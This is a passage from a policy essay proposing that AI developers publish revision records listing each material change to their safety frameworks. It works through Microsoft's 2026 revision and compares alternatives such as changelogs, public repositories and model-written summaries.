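Lawmakers would also have to decide which documents the duty covers. If it covered only the legal frameworks, OpenAI and Anthropic could change their more detailed policies without listing the changes. If it covered every voluntary safety document, companies might stop publishing some of them. A reasonable compromise would cover any document that the legal framework relies on. OpenAI's legal framework, for example, refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how the company governs deployment decisions.

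## Writing a revision record, with a worked example

A revision record is a document a developer publishes with each new version of its framework. It lists every material change, with the old and new wording, the direction of the change and the reason for it. No AI developer appears to have published a complete one. Anthropic comes closest, though Zhu says it meets the proposed enumeration duty only "voluntarily and incompletely".

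A developer could write a record in six steps:

1. Freeze the old text. Before anyone edits it, save the published file, its hash, a plain-text copy and the companion documents in force at the time.
2. Produce a redline against the frozen file and number each marked passage. An internal draft is a poor starting point, because it may differ from what readers saw.
3. List each material change, using the six-part test. Give the old wording, the new wording, the direction and the reason.
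4. Put the weakenings first, on a single page.
5. Have someone outside the drafting team check the list against the redline. Every numbered passage should lead either to an entry or to the label "editorial".
6. Publish the old text, the new text, the redline and the record together, and notify named readers the same day.

An entry's verb largely determines whether readers can tell the direction of a change. In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that version 3.2 of its policy "authorizes" its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, to request outside review of risk reports. Readers can tell from this who gained which power. Four weeks later, Anthropic wrote that version 3.3 "refines our approach to off-cycle updates regarding the risks of individual models", which could mean more updates or fewer. A developer can avoid this ambiguity by allowing only a few labels,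 such as "stronger", "weaker", "new", "removed" and "moved".

The outside check matters because even a careful reader makes mistakes. In rechecking their own work, Zhu changed 43 of the codes for what had happened to a commitment, such as whether the developer had weakened or dropped it. The checker could come from a company's internal audit team.

The named readers should include customers, auditors, employees, regulators and anyone who has published an assessment of the old version, such as Stelling and colleagues. For a system card, the developer can add the bridge table linking the old and new risk judgments.

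### Microsoft's revision of February 2026

Zhu found 21 material changes in Microsoft's 2026 revision: nine weakenings, four strengthenings and eight new commitments. In its six-item changelog, Microsoft clearly announced one change of each kind, mentioned five others vaguely and left out the remaining 13.

The entries below draw on Microsoft's 2025 framework and its 2026 replacement. Microsoft did not write these entries, so the last column contains only the reasons Microsoft has given publicly for each change. Two of the changes concern how Microsoft tests its models. It first screens them with general benchmarks, a step it calls a leading indicator assessment. Models that do well enough go on to a deeper capability assessment, which tests for particular dangerous abilities.

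| Published line | Old commitment | New commitment | Direction | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations" | Discuss how to improve the framework "every six months" | Do so "at least every twelve months" | Weaker: the maximum interval doubles | Regulatory obligations |
| "Adjusting the cadence by which we repeat deeper capability assessment" | Repeat it "at least once every six months" | Repeat it after "material changes to the deployed model's risk profile" | Weaker: no maximum interval | "Emerging industry standards", not named |
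| "Aligning the scope our framework to that of regulations" | Screen any model that Microsoft is optimising for frontier capabilities or expects may have them | Screen any model covered by "frontier model requirements under applicable laws" | Weaker: Microsoft's own expectations no longer trigger screening | Alignment with regulations |
| The same line | Screen any model pre-trained with more than 10^26 operations | The same new wording | Probably stronger: EU law presumes systemic risk above 10^25 | Alignment with regulations |
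| None | "We will revisit our list of tracked capabilities frequently" | Continue to study new risks, with no stated frequency | Weaker | None |
| "Adding harmful manipulation and loss of control as tracked high-risk capabilities" | Neither risk on the list | Both on the list, without thresholds | New | New laws and the EU Code |

The recorded reason for the first change is incomplete. California and the EU Code require a review at least once a year, which explains why Microsoft chose twelve months as the limit. But a six-month interval would also comply, so the legal obligations don't explain why Microsoft gave it up. There may be a good reason, such as Microsoft having found that six months was too short to learn anything new, but only Microsoft can supply it.

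Microsoft still screens models at least every six months, which limits the effect of the new schedule for deeper assessments. A material change could also trigger a deeper assessment sooner than the old schedule would have. But if Microsoft doesn't change a deployed model, it may never have to repeat the deeper assessment, even if outsiders find better ways to draw out the model's abilities. It is unclear whether such a discovery would count as a change to the model's "risk profile".

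Microsoft's new scope depends on laws that legislatures can amend. An amendment could change which models the framework covers without any edit to its text, so a redline would not show the change. The entry should therefore state which models are in scope on the date of publication.

Microsoft has defined low, medium, high and critical levels for the other three risks, but not yet for the two new ones. According to the appendix, it is still researching how to evaluate the new risks and what level of risk to accept. The published line about them is accurate, but a reader would probably assume from it that Microsoft had already defined their levels.

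Microsoft's changelog also omits some improvements. For example, the company now promises to disclose, where applicable, how qualified third parties took part in its evaluations, but the closest entry in the changelog is "Other edits and additions for clarity and transparency". A fuller record would have made the company look better on this point.

The record should have an entry for Microsoft's deletion of a sentence on monitoring, though this deletion is harder to judge than the others. In 2025, Microsoft said it used "other forms of monitoring" as appropriate, and gave automated monitoring of a model's chain of thought (its written reasoning) as an example. Removing only the example would not be material under the rule on lists, but Microsoft removed the general statement too. The same passage now includes a new commitment to investigate serious incidents, which needs its own entry.

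The record should also confirm that certain important commitments have not changed. Microsoft still promises, in the same words as before, to pause development and deployment if it identifies a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate. After Anthropic's and Meta's revisions, many readers would look for that promise first.

Listing all 21 changes would take one person about three working days, assuming an hour per entry, the same guess used earlier to estimate the work a legal duty would require.

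### Alternatives to a full record

| Form | What readers learn | What they can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redline alone | Every edit | Direction, reason and importance | Each reader has to sort the edits |
| Changelog alone | The changes the developer chose to mention, often with reasons | Everything else | A few hours of writing |
| Public code repository | The differences between any two saved versions | Direction and often reasons | Some technical skill, and keeping the text in a simple format |
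| Machine-written summary | A quick overview | Deletions, and which way a change went | Someone has to check it |
| Revision record | Each material change, with its direction and reason | Changes that both the author and the checker overlooked | Days of work for the developer |

#### Public repositories

A code repository is an online archive where programmers keep files and their history. Each saved set of edits, called a commit, has a date and usually a short explanation, and anyone with access can compare two commits. If a developer published every edit to its framework this way, readers could see when each sentence changed.

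OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, in a public repository. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI announced that it would regularly publish new versions there and would stop writing a blog post for every update. It also put the text in the public domain, so anyone can keep and republish old versions. Other developers could easily do the same.

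But the repository doesn't contain a full edit history. An October 2025 copy of its front page shows that OpenAI had made only three commits, so readers could compare releases but not follow individual edits. The archive of released versions starts with the second release, from February 2025, so it omits the original from May 2024.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that anyone at the company can propose changes and that dozens of people have contributed text. Three commits can't show much of that process. OpenAI may have good reason to keep the process private, since staff might suggest fewer changes if outsiders could read every rejected idea. The same post argues that published rules "constrain change by requiring any change to be explicit". That is true of the text, but readers still have to find the change and work out why OpenAI made it.

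The 18 August 2026 entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) lists four changes, including the removal of "outdated guidance for pre-reasoning models", before mentioning "a few other small changes and copy edits". The entry gives a reason for the removal but doesn't identify the guidance. A reader could find the deleted text by comparing the versions before and after the change, so the notes and an up-to-date archive are more useful together than alone.

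#### Machine-written summaries

A language model can summarise a revision in minutes, but someone needs to check the result, as ConductAtlas's false alarms about OpenAI's pages show. Several studies have measured how well models do parts of this job.

*AbsenceBench* tested whether models could find deleted text when given both the original and edited documents. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that models scored between 86.2% and 99.5% at finding insertions, on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. For deletions, the scores fell by an average of 56.9%. The suggested explanation is that models attend to the words in a text, and a deletion leaves no words to attend to. Putting placeholders where text had been deleted improved the results. This suggests giving a model a redline, which marks deletions, instead of two clean texts.

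*AbsenceBench* dates from June 2025, and newer models may do much better. But it tested only simple deletions, and the researchers warned that solving it would not prove that models can handle omissions in general.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* examined the harder task of detecting omissions in AI-written medical notes. In one case, a model approved a note after the researchers removed every mention of a critical examination finding. A system that checked the facts one at a time caught the omission. A developer could similarly ask a model about each old commitment separately, which is more likely to reveal a missing one than asking for a general summary.

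Identifying the direction of a change is a separate problem. In *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment*, Chang, Ang and Sun (2026) had experts label 1,000 pairs of Chinese government directives by whether the later directive continued, broadened, narrowed or reversed the earlier one, or concerned a different policy. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3 chose the right label only 42% to 44% of the time. Always answering "a different policy" would have been right 27% of the time.

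All four models did worst or nearly worst on narrowed policies, the category closest to a weakened commitment because it includes relaxed obligations. They did better on reversals, which usually contain explicit language about repealing an earlier document.

These results probably understate how well a current model would handle a safety framework. The four models are more than a year old, and the task included deciding whether two directives concerned the same policy. About half of the error for Qwen3-32B, the best model without special training, came from that decision. Someone comparing two versions of a framework can match the passages first. Chang and colleagues also trained a small open model on the experts' labels, and its labels matched the experts' about as well as two experts' labels matched each other.

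Zhu's results for safety frameworks are much better. In three fresh runs, a Claude model coded what had happened to each of the 710 commitments, and its agreement with the final codes was 0.91 to 0.92, where 1 is perfect. But the same model had helped produce the final codes, so these scores partly measure its consistency with itself.

For now, a developer could reasonably use a model to draft the list and search for missing entries, with a person making the final decisions. Another company's model would be better for the search because it is less likely to miss the same entries as the first model.

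### How a record can fail

The most obvious danger is that the record contains so many flags that nobody reads them, which drug regulators know as warning fatigue and try to avoid. Anthropic's version 3.0 weakened 56 commitments, and listing them at 15 words each would take 840 words, too many for a one-page summary. The developer should reserve the summary for weakened commitments on thresholds, security, outside scrutiny and responses to dangerous results. It should give only totals there for other changes and put their entries in the full list. It should choose these subjects in advance so that it can't leave an embarrassing change out of the summary by calling it unimportant.

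Listing the weakened commitments first could also make a good revision look bad. Google DeepMind's version 3.1, for example, weakened six commitments but strengthened ten and added eleven. Putting these totals at the top of the record would correct that impression without hiding the weakened commitments.

A complete rewrite can make a redline unreadable. The developer could instead publish a table with a row for each old commitment, showing whether it was kept, changed, moved or dropped. For Anthropic's version 3.0, this would take 69 rows, plus 26 for the new commitments. Anthropic could still publish one, and Zhu's public coding sheet would be a good starting point. In future, a developer could also rearrange the old sentences first, without changing them, and then edit the wording. A redline of the second stage would show only the changes in wording.

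Direction labels are a problem because the author chooses them and has an interest in the result. Even people with no such interest can find the choice difficult. In Chang and colleagues' study, two experts separately labelled the same pairs. In 20 cases, both thought the later directive had continued, broadened or narrowed the earlier policy, but they chose the same one of those three labels in only seven.

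Microsoft's commitment to publish its revisions shows how one revision can be read as both stronger and weaker. In 2025, Microsoft promised to publish updates when it adopted them, "where appropriate". It now promises to publish all material revisions within 30 days, and says it "may" publish them at once where appropriate. Microsoft could fairly call the new commitment stronger because it sets a firm deadline, while a critic could call it weaker because immediate publication has become optional. The record should list the two changes separately and base each label on the obligation, not on its likely effect on risk. If the checker disagrees with a label, the developer should publish the disagreement. The developer should also be able to label a change "unclear", with an explanation.

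When a change is too sensitive to quote, the developer can still publish the section number, the subject, the direction of the change, the reason for withholding the wording and the role of the person who compared the two texts. An invented example is "Section 4.2, on insider access controls, is now weaker. We have withheld the wording because it would help attackers. Internal audit compared both versions."

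The developer should also publish a hash of the unredacted file on the same day. A regulator that later obtains the file can use the hash to confirm that nobody has altered it since. The hash should cover the whole file, because if it covered only a redacted number, anyone could work out that number by hashing every plausible value until one matched.

### Checking a finished record

Someone judging a record can work through this list in an hour or two:

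1. Open the old file and check that its hash matches the one in the record.
2. Choose five marked passages from the redline at random. Each should lead to an entry or to the label "editorial".
3. Choose three important commitments from the old text, and find each one in the new text or in the list of changes.
4. Check that the entries quote the numbers and verbs from both versions, since "six months" and "will" are easy to lose in a paraphrase.
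5. Ask whether each reason explains the change. Microsoft's reference to regulatory obligations fails this test.
6. Find out who checked the list, and whether that person helped to draft the revision.
7. Look for withheld passages, and check that each one has a direction and a reason.
8. Compare the record's publication date with the date the new version took effect.

Checking a random sample of changes will expose a changelog that omits many of them, but can easily miss a few omissions. Suppose a reader picks five of Microsoft's 21 material changes at random and looks for them in the changelog, which mentions eight of the 21 at least vaguely. The chance that it mentions all five is (8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4) ÷ (21 × 20 × 19 × 18 × 17), or about 0.3%, so the reader would almost certainly find that the changelog is incomplete. If it had left out only two of the 21, the same check would miss both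 57% of the time. Finding them reliably would require comparing the full texts.
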